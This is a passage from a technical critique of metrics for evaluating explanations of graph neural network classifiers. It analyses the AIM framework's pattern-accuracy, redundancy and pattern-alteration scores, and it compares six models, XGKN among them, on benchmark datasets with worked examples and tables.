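Proszewska and Siddharth use this distance in A2, their measure of model-level accuracy. For learned patterns $H_1, \dots, H_m$ and known patterns $E_1, \dots, E_k$, they compute

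$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\, \min_{i=1,\dots,m} \mathrm{GED}(H_i, E_j)$$

and report one minus the result, so that 1 is the best score. GED is the edit distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't say how they scale it, which makes the scores hard to interpret. One option is to divide by the total number of nodes and edges in the two graphs. The table shows the effect on BA-2motifs if a model has only one pattern.

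| Learned pattern | Edits to house | Edits to ring | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Five-node ring | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Five-node path | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| House with a three-node tail | 6 | 7 | 0.76 |

A model that has learned only the ring scores 0.98, although it has no pattern for the house class. Even as an explanation of "house" alone, the ring would score 0.95. The path contains neither motif but scores much higher than the pattern that contains a complete house, because surplus nodes lower the score more than missing the edge that distinguishes the classes. Pattern size therefore affects the score considerably, and models differ in the sizes they allow.

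Proszewska and Siddharth scored four models, which got between 0.68 and 0.83 on three datasets. If they scaled the distance as in the table, a single path would beat all four on BA-2motifs, where the best model scored 0.80. Without such a baseline, readers can't tell whether 0.80 is a good score.

Extra learned patterns don't lower the score, because only the best match for each known pattern counts. A model with one filter that matches the house perfectly, one that matches the ring perfectly and 14 meaningless filters scores 1. More filters also make a lucky match more likely. If a random filter has a 10% chance of coming close to the house, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four filters and 81% with 16.

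Also averaging in the other direction, from each learned pattern to the nearest known one, would penalise the meaningless filters. Checking whether a pattern is closer to its own class's motif than to the other class's would help with the similarity of the house and the ring. Neither remedy helps when the right answer is a rule. On BAMultiShapes, class 1 requires exactly two of the house, the grid and the wheel, and a model that learned all three patterns could match every known motif without showing this rule.

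Shin and colleagues instead measure accuracy by matching the learned pattern to the known one and computing an IoU over both nodes and edges. PAGE scored between 0.33 and 0.91 on the five datasets with known answers, and XGNN between 0.23 and 0.69. This measure also penalises surplus parts. For example, a complete house with ten surplus nodes and edges in total would score 0.52, the same as PAGE's score on BA-house. But a ring would score 0.91 against a house.

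### Redundancy within a set

A model with 16 filters may have learned 16 patterns or the same one 16 times. Proszewska and Siddharth measure this with M3, which compares the total responses $\varphi_i$ and $\varphi_j$ of every graph in the dataset to two patterns:

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=i+1}^{m} \left|\rho(\varphi_i, \varphi_j)\right|$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two patterns rank all the graphs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. They again report one minus the result, so a higher score means less redundancy.

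The printed formula gives only half the average correlation, because $m$ patterns form $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Three perfectly correlated filters have three pairs, so the sum is 3 and the result is 3/6, or 0.5. The reported score would then be 0.5, although complete redundancy should score 0. Proszewska and Siddharth give the range of every metric as 0 to 1, so their program may use the correct average. A reported score of 0.6 means an average correlation of 0.4 if the program uses the correct average, but 0.8 if it uses the printed formula.

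They found significant redundancy in the models they tested, which could have causes other than duplicate patterns. In a kernel network that adds up responses, every filter tends to respond more strongly to larger graphs, so two filters with different shapes may rank graphs of very different sizes in much the same order. One can check for this by computing the correlations within groups of similarly sized graphs.

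M3 also counts opposite patterns as redundant. Suppose one pattern responds only to houses and another only to rings. Every graph in BA-2motifs has exactly one of these motifs, so the correlation between the patterns is −1 and its absolute value is 1. M3 would therefore give this pair the worst possible score, while A2 would give it a perfect one. Either pattern alone would be enough for the network, but a reader would want to see both.

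### Predictions about new graphs

A pattern that describes what a network responds to should predict the network's answers on untried graphs. Wang and Shen tested this on a GCN that was 99.6% accurate on Motif, whose graphs have nodes in five colours. Two of the generated patterns, for House-X (a house with extra edges) and Complete-4 (four nodes all joined to each other), only partly resembled the true motifs, but the GCN still gave each a probability of 1.

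Wang and Shen looked for what each generated pattern had in common with the true motif. For Complete-4, they concluded that the network checks only whether every node has three neighbours of a different colour from its own. They drew other motifs that fit this description and attached each one to the same 5,000 ordinary graphs. They did the same for House-X.

| Class | Attached motif | Graphs the network put in the class |
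|---|---|---|
| House-X | The true motif | 99.8% |
| House-X | Eight false motifs that fit the description | 55–88% each |
| Complete-4 | The true motif | 100% |
| Complete-4 | Six false motifs that fit the description | 59–61% each |
| Complete-4 | One more false motif that fits the description | 0.04% |

The generated patterns therefore revealed a real flaw that test accuracy had missed. But the descriptions are incomplete, because the network must also respond to something that Wang and Shen did not identify. One false motif for Complete-4 fooled the network on only two of its 5,000 graphs, and the other six failed to fool it about 40% of the time.

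The experiment would be more convincing if it also tested false motifs that do not fit the description. If the network mistook those for real motifs just as often, the description would not explain the errors. The dataset provides a partial control, because its class of ordinary graphs contains motifs with one edge missing, and the network's high accuracy shows that it usually does not mistake these for real motifs.

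Wang and Shen ran a similar test for MUTAG, where their pattern for the mutagenic class had five NO₂ groups. They attached 15 nodes to each of 1,000 small random graphs. These nodes formed between zero and five NO₂ groups, and any left over were random.

| NO₂ groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs classified as mutagenic | 1.6% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 24.2% | 60.4% | 92.9% |

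The test confirms that NO₂ pushes the prediction towards "mutagenic", and that one group is rarely enough in these graphs. It doesn't show that the network counts groups, because this GCN averages its node vectors, so two separate copies of a graph give the same output as one copy despite having twice as many groups. The share of atoms in NO₂ groups probably matters more than the number of groups, and in this experiment the two rise together. The random graphs are not molecules, so the percentages may not hold for real compounds.

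The same approach could also test a warning from Lu and colleagues that their GCN might classify any graph with a triangle as a house graph. The test would attach a lone triangle to the random part of BA-2motifs graphs and check whether the GCN classifies them as house graphs.

### The tests on the toy data

We can compare the tests on the toy dataset because we know the idealised classifier responds only to houses. We turn each pattern in the table into the rule "house if the graph contains this pattern", allowing extra edges between the pattern's nodes. The last column shows the rule's results on two new graphs. One is a house without a tail. The other, which contains no house, is a five-node ring joined by an edge to a separate triangle.

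| Pattern | Class score | Coverage | Rule fidelity | Edits to house | New graphs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| House with the five-node tail | 1 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Triangle | 0 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Five fully joined nodes | 1 | 0% | 50% | 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Five-node ring | 0 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Five-node tail | 0 | 100% | 50% | 2 | 1 of 2 |

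The triangle passes on rule fidelity, because only the house graphs in this dataset contain one, but it fails on class score. The five fully joined nodes have a perfect class score but fail on rule fidelity. Only the house and the house with a tail pass on both. More graphs from the same dataset would never separate these two, since every graph has the tail. M3 would mark them as redundant, because they respond to exactly the same graphs, but it wouldn't show which one to keep.

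Edit distance identifies the house, but only because we already know that the house is the planted motif. It also ranks the ring and the tail, which the classifier labels "no house", above three of the other patterns. As with overlap scores for subgraphs, a close match to the planted motif doesn't show that a trained network uses it.

Testing on new graphs can distinguish the house from the house with a tail even when the correct pattern is unknown, but only if the graphs are well chosen. Testing on a house without a tail can show that the tail is unnecessary, but it cannot rule out the triangle alone as the pattern. Testing on a ring with a triangle can rule out the triangle, but it cannot show that the tail is unnecessary. One wrong prediction refutes a rule, whereas correct predictions support it only for graphs like those tested. The most useful new graphs are therefore those on which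 two patterns that have not yet been refuted give different predictions.

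## Checking whether the two kinds agree: six models compared

Prototype networks and graph kernel networks offer both kinds of explanation. Their patterns describe the model, and an explainer can mark a subgraph for each prediction. If a kernel network detects houses with a house-shaped filter, then replacing that filter with another shape should change which nodes the explainer marks. Proszewska and Siddharth turned this idea into two measures, M1 and M2, and used them to compare six models. Their comparison shows that such checks can be useful but are easy to misread.

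### Altering the patterns

Let $H_1, \dots, H_m$ be a network's patterns and $h$ its explainer. M1 and M2 replace every pattern with an altered copy, leave the rest of the network as it was, and explain every graph in the dataset $D$ again. If $h'$ is the explainer applied to the altered network, both measures compute

$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{G \in D} \mathrm{IoU}\big(h(G), h'(G)\big)$$

and report one minus the result. A score of 0 means that no subgraph moved, and a score near 1 means that almost all the marked nodes changed.

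M1 alters node features. Each node of a pattern has a 0.5 chance of receiving a random feature from the dataset. M2 alters edges, switching each pair of nodes between joined and unjoined with a probability of 0.5. Each pair therefore ends up joined half the time whatever it was before, so the new pattern is a random graph. A five-node house comes out as a house again only about 6% of the time.

M1 is milder and sometimes changes nothing. If 70% of a dataset's atoms were carbon, M1 would leave a discrete filter of six carbon nodes unchanged in 38% of draws. On BA-2motifs and BAMultiShapes, the prototype and kernel networks receive no node features, so M1 has nothing to alter.

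Proszewska and Siddharth infer from a low score that the network may not be using its patterns as intended. But a network that uses them as intended can also score low, and one that doesn't can score high.

### Movement that does not come from the patterns

An explainer that varies between runs produces movement even if nobody touches the patterns. M1 and M2 therefore mean something only next to the overlap of repeated runs on the unaltered network, which is what I5 measures if both runs use the same trained network. Here are four imaginary explainers, the last of which marks five random nodes in a graph of 25:

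| Explainer | Overlap of repeated runs (I5) | Overlap after altering the patterns | M2 | Movement beyond the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random step, patterns unused | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| No random step, patterns used | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Varies between runs, patterns unused | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Random nodes | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 |

By M2 alone, the random explainer is the best of the four, and the one explainer whose subgraphs respond to the patterns comes third. The last column corrects this. It is the overlap of repeated runs minus the overlap after the alteration, or equivalently

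$$\mathrm{I5} + \mathrm{M2} - 1$$

Noise in an explainer also limits the size of the effect we can measure. If its repeated runs overlap by 0.5 and random subgraphs of the same size overlap by 0.12, the corrected score can hardly exceed the difference, 0.38.

The same difficulty is well known in work on image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, all together or one layer at a time, and checking that the explanation changes. M1 and M2 are a narrow form of this test that randomises only the patterns. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that uninformative random maps get excellent scores on the test. Guided Backpropagation did badly on it, yet clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image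 and measured the effect on the output. They concluded that the test can't separate an explanation's response to the model from its noise, and shouldn't be used to rank methods.

Versions for GNNs exist too. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compares edge scores from a trained GNN with those from an untrained one. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) calls such a check necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. This seems right for M1 and M2 too, provided one first deals with the noise.

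The noise varies so much in practice that one has to measure it each time. *GRAFT* (2026), which selects the node features that matter most to a GNN, reports the overlap between selections for networks trained from different random seeds. It ranges from 0.11 for GAT on one dataset to 1.00 for GIN on another. Scored as in M1, the selections would move by between 0 and 0.89 even though no pattern was altered. These are features rather than subgraphs, though, and retraining adds variation that M1 and M2 don't have. Verma and colleagues measured a noise floor for their own explainer by rerunning it with several seeds on 20 graphs from each dataset, which takes little enough computation to do routinely. Sampling can also reduce the noise, as *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes for the original test.

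### Patterns that matter without moving the subgraph

The opposite error is just as easy to make. One example is a kernel network with a single triangle filter, applied to the toy graph. SHAPExplainer divides the filter's importance among the nodes in proportion to their responses. If the explanation keeps the four highest-scoring nodes, these are nodes 1, 2, 3 and 5 under the random walk kernel from the discussion of graph filters. Replacing the triangle with a three-node path shrinks the responses but keeps their order, so the explanation stays the same as long as the filter still counts towards the predicted class. This graph therefore contributes nothing to M2, even though the total response has fallen from 1,500 to 848, which could easily change the prediction.

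A more direct check is to count how many predictions change after the alteration, or measure how far accuracy falls. This check doesn't use an explainer, so an explainer's noise can't distort it. If a network stays accurate with random patterns, its learned patterns don't explain its predictions. If accuracy falls sharply but the explainer's subgraphs don't change, either the network depends on the patterns and the explainer fails to detect this, or many different patterns favour the same nodes, as in the toy example.

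Large subgraphs also limit how high M1 and M2 can be. Two explanations that each contain 23 of a graph's 25 nodes share at least 21, so their overlap is at least 0.84 and M2 can't exceed 0.16, however much the patterns matter. This is a concern for datasets without a known answer, because Proszewska and Siddharth choose the cut-off for those by the sum of I1 and I2, which barely penalizes surplus nodes. They don't report how large the resulting subgraphs are.

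Binder and colleagues give another reason to expect explanations of prototype networks to change only a little. If a network's unaltered early layers don't respond to some part of the input, nothing built on top of them can respond to it either, so a faithful explanation will leave that part out both before and after the alteration. ProtGNN's prototypes sit on top of an ordinary GNN that M1 and M2 leave unchanged. Some of its explanation should therefore survive, and only a noisier explainer would score "better" by changing more.

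A high corrected score doesn't show that the two explanations look alike. A ring-shaped filter might govern which part of the tail gets marked. Altering the filter would then move the marked subgraph, but a ring and a piece of tail would still disagree as explanations. Comparing the shapes directly would reveal this. It's also the only option for patterns that a generator produced after training, since the network contains nothing to alter. *LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to rule-based methods, which often measure how well a rule fits in an unreadable intermediate concept space and overlook whether it holds in the subgraphs that users finally get.

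### The comparison

M1 and M2 belong to AIM, a framework of ten scores named after its three parts: accuracy, instance-level and model-level. A1 and A2 measure the match with known answers, I1 measures sufficiency, I2 necessity, I3 and I4 robustness, I5 consistency, and M3 redundancy. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Proszewska and Siddharth intend AIM to show where a model's explanations are weak, and they don't combine the scores into a total.

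They applied it to GIN and GAT, the prototype network ProtGNN, the kernel networks GKNN and KerGNN, and their own kernel network, XGKN. The six datasets are BA-2motifs, BAMultiShapes, MUTAG, a set of proteins, and two sets of social graphs labelled by film genre. Only the first three have known answers. GIN and GAT have no built-in patterns, so they have no scores for A2, M1, M2 or M3.

### Choosing an explainer for each model

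Before comparing models, Proszewska and Siddharth had to pick an explainer for each. These are the average overlaps with the planted motif on BA-2motifs:

| Model | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value sampling | SHAPExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | – |
| GAT | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | – |
| ProtGNN | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| GKNN | – | – | 0.20 | 0.49 |
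| KerGNN | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| XGKN | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

For GIN, switching from GNNExplainer to Integrated Gradients doubles the overlap. A1 therefore depends on the explainer as well as the model. With GNNExplainer alone, GIN would have ranked below KerGNN instead of well above it.

Marking the entire graph scores an overlap of 0.20, which serves as the baseline. GAT barely exceeds it with any explainer. Its own attention weights score 0.20 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which suggests that the best available cut-off kept nearly the whole graph. An overlap below 0.20 is worse than uninformative, because it means that the explainer concentrated its scores on the wrong nodes and even the most generous cut-off lost much of the motif.

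The choice also depended on running time. SHAPExplainer took 47 seconds on ProtGNN because ProtGNN has to search for the subgraphs it compares, so Proszewska and Siddharth used Shapley value sampling there, which took 3.6 seconds. On GKNN, SHAPExplainer was faster, taking 0.19 seconds compared with 23 for Shapley value sampling. They used Integrated Gradients for GIN and GAT, and SHAPExplainer for the kernel networks.

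Using only one explainer per model is a reasonable way to limit the work, but it lowers ProtGNN's score on MUTAG. ProtGNN's overlap there is 0.65 with the explainer chosen for it and 0.76 with GNNExplainer. Most of its apparent disadvantage on that dataset comes from the choice of explainer.

### Accurate predictions, inaccurate explanations

The models' percentage accuracies, with XGKN included for later, were as follows:

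| Model | BA-2motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG | Proteins | Film genres (two) | Film genres (three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 92.4 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 45.1 |
| GIN | 99.6 | 94.5 | 81.5 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| ProtGNN | 100.0 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 66.1 | 78.3 | 45.2 |
| GKNN | 99.2 | 90.7 | 75.7 | 68.5 | 61.1 | 44.1 |
| KerGNN | 99.4 | 90.4 | 81.9 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 43.7 |
| XGKN | 100.0 | 92.8 | 84.2 | 74.5 | 71.3 | 45.6 |

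Proszewska and Siddharth call the accuracies of the five existing models comparable. That description is fair for BA-2motifs but less accurate for the two-genre dataset, where ProtGNN's accuracy is 17 points higher than GKNN's. On the three-genre dataset, every model misclassifies more than half of the graphs, so the explanations there mostly describe wrong predictions.

These are the scores against known answers, with the explainers they selected:

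| Model | BA-2motifs, A1 | BA-2motifs, A2 | BAMultiShapes, A1 | BAMultiShapes, A2 | MUTAG, A1 | MUTAG, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.51 | – | 0.21 | – | 0.78 | – |
| GAT | 0.26 | – | 0.17 | – | 0.73 | – |
| ProtGNN | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GKNN | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| KerGNN | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| XGKN | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

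ProtGNN classifies every BA-2motifs graph correctly, but its subgraphs' overlap with the motif is only 0.33, compared with 0.51 for GIN, which has no interpretable parts. Proszewska and Siddharth conclude that adding interpretable components doesn't guarantee good explanations, and these results support that. They don't show that ProtGNN's explanations are unfaithful, though. Its subgraphs matched the motif less well than GKNN's, but ProtGNN beat the kernel networks on necessity and on sufficiency, meaning that its subgraphs better preserved the prediction. This could happen if the network doesn't rely on the whole motif, which is possible on BA-2motifs. I2 is a poor measure of necessity, so the sufficiency result is the stronger evidence.

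The scores in the BAMultiShapes column are all low. Each graph in the dataset has 40 nodes, according to Debian's *ba_multi_shapes.py*, a copy of the code that loads it. If a graph's two motifs have ten nodes in total, marking all 40 nodes gives a score of 0.25, which is higher than five of the six models achieved. The average also depends on how class 0 graphs are scored, since the reason for their label is often an absent motif. The paper doesn't explain how it handles such graphs.

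On MUTAG, by contrast, nearly every pairing of model and explainer scores between 0.64 and 0.80, so the dataset hardly separates good explainers from bad ones. Overlaps that high would be surprising if the known answer were a three-atom NO₂ group in an 18-atom molecule. The known answers probably cover much of each molecule. Scoring an explanation that marks every atom would show whether they do.

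The pattern scores (A2) don't match the subgraph scores (A1). KerGNN has the worst patterns of the four on BA-2motifs (0.68) but ties with ProtGNN on subgraphs. GKNN has the best patterns on BAMultiShapes (0.83) but an A1 of only 0.17, so a reader who saw only its filters would expect much better subgraphs than it produces. The subgraph score should count for more here, because A2 gives a generous score to any small graph that resembles the motifs.

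### Inconsistent subgraphs, idle patterns

In the prototype and kernel networks, repeated explanations overlapped poorly, especially on real data. Altering the patterns did not substantially change the subgraphs. The patterns were also highly redundant, with many responding to the same graphs.

The first two findings are hard to reconcile. If repeated runs on one network overlap by 0.4, altering the patterns should give an M2 of about 0.6 even when the patterns do nothing, so I5 and M2 should normally add up to at least one. If both are around 0.5, the patterns have no visible effect beyond noise. If both are well below 0.5, the two measures can't have come from the same conditions, most likely because I5 includes retraining while M2 keeps most of the network fixed. Proszewska and Siddharth describe I5 both with and without retraining. Anyone repeating the comparison should rerun the explainer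 on one unaltered network and use that overlap as the baseline.

They conclude, with suitable caution, that the models "might not" be using the learned concepts as effectively as intended. Redundancy among the filters doesn't obviously explain the weak response. If only one filter were altered, others that do the same job might compensate, but M1 and M2 alter them all. The weak response could come from a kernel that favours nodes with dense surroundings under almost any filter, as in the example of the triangle and the path. The filters would then affect the prediction without directing the explanation.

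ProtGNN's subgraphs were also less robust to small changes in the input than those of the kernel networks. Proszewska and Siddharth attribute this to ProtGNN's subgraph sampling. GIN gave better explanations than GAT, although GAT's attention weights are supposed to make it easier to interpret.

### What XGKN changes

XGKN starts from KerGNN and makes four changes. The most interesting one is to the kernel, which counts only walks that start at the centre of each neighbourhood:

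$$K(G_v, H_i) = \sum_{p=0}^{|H_i|}\ \sum_{u,\,v',\,u'} \big(S^T A_\times^{p}\, S\big)_{(v,v'),(u,u')}$$

Here $v$ is the centre, $u$ is any node in its neighbourhood, $v'$ and $u'$ are any nodes in the filter, and $S$ holds the similarities between their features. The effect is visible on the toy graph with a triangle filter, no labels and walks of up to two steps:

| Nodes | All walks | Walks from the centre |
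|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 276 | 81 |
| 5 | 189 | 63 |
| 3 | 192 | 57 |
| 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | 105 | 39 |
| 10 | 42 | 21 |

Counting from the centre moves node 5, whose neighbourhood is a triangle, above node 3. But a path filter still ranks all ten nodes in the same order as the triangle filter does (45, 35, 33, 23 and 13), so the new kernel alone doesn't make the ranking depend on the filter's shape. Node 4 also remains tied with the tail. The actual model uses wider neighbourhoods, of two or four steps, which should help separate them.

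XGKN also normalises the node features, so that a filter can't get a stronger response merely by having larger numbers in it. In place of a sum over nodes, it aggregates the responses by negative entropy:

$$f_{\text{agg}}^{(i)}(R) = \sum_{v=1}^{n} \frac{R_{vi}}{\lVert R\rVert} \log \frac{R_{vi}}{\lVert R\rVert}$$

where $R_{vi}$ is the response of node $v$'s neighbourhood to filter $i$. Consider a single filter and four nodes. The responses 4, 0, 0, 0 and the responses 1, 1, 1, 1 have the same sum, but after division by the total the formula gives 0 for the concentrated responses and −1.39 for the even ones. The network thus learns whether a filter responds in one place or everywhere. Graph size still gets in, because even responses over 25 nodes give −3.22 and over 40 nodes −3.69.

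Entropy can reverse the order of nodes in the explanation. SHAPExplainer now divides a filter's importance in proportion to the terms of the entropy sum, so if two nodes have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the node with the 0.1 share gets 71% of the importance. This reversal happens only when a single share is large, which should be rare with many nodes and filters.

The last change is the predictor. KerGNN uses a small neural network, while XGKN uses as few layers as it needs, which in the experiments was a single linear layer. The case for this comes from an earlier workshop paper, *Graph Kernel Convolutions for Interpretable Classification*, in which Proszewska and Siddharth (2024) trained four kernel networks on BA-2motifs with two five-node filters each. The two that combined a linear layer with an extra loss tying each filter to a class learned recognisable house and ring filters. Replacing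 the linear layer with a neural network, or dropping the extra loss, gave filters that resembled the motifs less. All four networks were 98–100% accurate, so accuracy did not reveal the difference. The evidence is a drawing of one pair of filters per model, and XGKN keeps the linear layer but not the extra loss.

### Which scores rose

XGKN scored better than KerGNN on every measure that uses a known answer. Its subgraph overlap was 0.50 on BA-2motifs, against 0.33 for KerGNN, and 0.31 on BAMultiShapes, against 0.10. Its A2 was higher by between 0.01 and 0.09. XGKN was also more accurate on all six datasets. Proszewska and Siddharth report better necessity scores and better agreement between patterns and subgraphs than in earlier kernel networks, but they don't list sufficiency, robustness or consistency in their summary of the gains.

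XGKN's gains over the other models are smaller. GIN with Integrated Gradients identifies the BA-2motifs motif just as well, at 0.51. GKNN's patterns are closer to the known ones on both artificial datasets, and ProtGNN is more accurate on MUTAG and the two-genre dataset. XGKN's A2 on BA-2motifs is also much less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.13 compared with 0.01 for the other models, so some training runs evidently produced far better filters than others.

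The improvement over KerGNN depends entirely on SHAPExplainer. With each of the three general-purpose explainers, XGKN's overlap is lower than KerGNN's, by a wide margin on BA-2motifs (0.10 against 0.33 with Integrated Gradients) and slightly on MUTAG. Proszewska and Siddharth see a synergy between their explainer and their model. They may be right, since the new kernel ties each response to the node that SHAPExplainer credits. But Shapley value sampling measures how adding or removing parts of the input changes the output, and it scores 0.41 on GIN but only 0.11 on XGKN, about half of what marking the whole graph would score. So the nodes that affect XGKN's output may be mostly outside the motif, while SHAPExplainer marks nodes inside it. The entropy step complicates this interpretation, because removing one node changes every other node's share. It would help to measure M2 with a proper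 baseline, and to delete the nodes each explainer marks and compare how many predictions change.

### How far the design supports the results

Proszewska and Siddharth designed the framework, the explainer and the winning model, and they built XGKN in response to weaknesses that AIM had revealed. That is a legitimate way to improve a model, but it means the same ten scores can't independently test XGKN. They do tune every model for accuracy rather than for its explanations, and they publish their code.

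KerGNN was more accurate in the 2024 workshop paper than in the later comparison. Its accuracy was 75.8% rather than 70.7% on the proteins, 74.4% rather than 71.1% on two genres, and 51.6% rather than 43.7% on three. All three of the older figures are also higher than XGKN's, so the claim that XGKN is the more accurate model looks shaky on these datasets. Different data splits or settings may account for the gap, and a more accurate KerGNN might have produced similar explanations.

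The cut-offs matter more than the paper allows. Proszewska and Siddharth chose each cut-off to maximise A1, then tested how KerGNN and XGKN fared with cut-offs 0.1 lower or higher:

| Model and dataset | Chosen cut-off | 0.1 lower | 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| KerGNN, BA-2motifs | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| XGKN, BA-2motifs | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| KerGNN, BAMultiShapes | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| XGKN, BAMultiShapes | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
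| KerGNN, MUTAG | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| XGKN, MUTAG | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

They describe the scores as quite consistent and report that a t-test found no significant differences. This seems inconsistent with their printed averages and standard deviations over ten splits. For XGKN on BAMultiShapes, an ordinary t-test would give a drop from 0.31 to 0.20 less than a one in a hundred chance of arising by chance alone. That single change of cut-off also takes XGKN from a clear lead to slightly below the reported scores of GIN and ProtGNN, though those might also fall if their cut-offs changed. A user without a known answer can't tune the cut-off this way and should expect a score nearer the lower figures. XGKN still scores higher than KerGNN at all three cut-offs.

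The comparison also uses a narrow set of six datasets. All the tasks are classifications of whole graphs, most of the graphs are small, and only three datasets can be checked against a known answer. Of those three, a network can solve BA-2motifs by counting edges, BAMultiShapes needs a rule rather than a subgraph as its explanation, and MUTAG barely distinguishes between explainers. One clear case is enough to show that good accuracy can go with poor explanations, but ranking the models requires more datasets.

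### A profile instead of a ranking

Averaging the tables gives three different orders:

| Model | Accuracy, six datasets | A1, three datasets | A2, three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGKN | 78.1% | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| GIN | 77.7% | 0.50 | – |
| ProtGNN | 77.3% | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| KerGNN | 76.2% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| GAT | 75.2% | 0.39 | – |
| GKNN | 73.2% | 0.49 | 0.80 |

GKNN ranks last for accuracy but first for patterns. An overall ranking would require deciding how much weight to give each measure and how to treat GIN, which has no patterns to score. Nerini and colleagues found the same problem with explainers. In their benchmark, some explainers were consistently hard to beat because any rival that matched them on one property did worse on another, but no explainer was best on every property.

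The separate scores are more useful for diagnosis. ProtGNN and KerGNN have almost the same average overlap, but ProtGNN's subgraphs do better on sufficiency and worse on robustness. For ProtGNN, it makes sense to explain each graph several times and to find out what the network uses in place of the motif, for example by adding edges elsewhere in a BA-2motifs graph and checking whether the prediction changes. For KerGNN, whose filters are poor and whose subgraphs respond weakly, it makes more sense to swap in random filters and check whether the accuracy drops.
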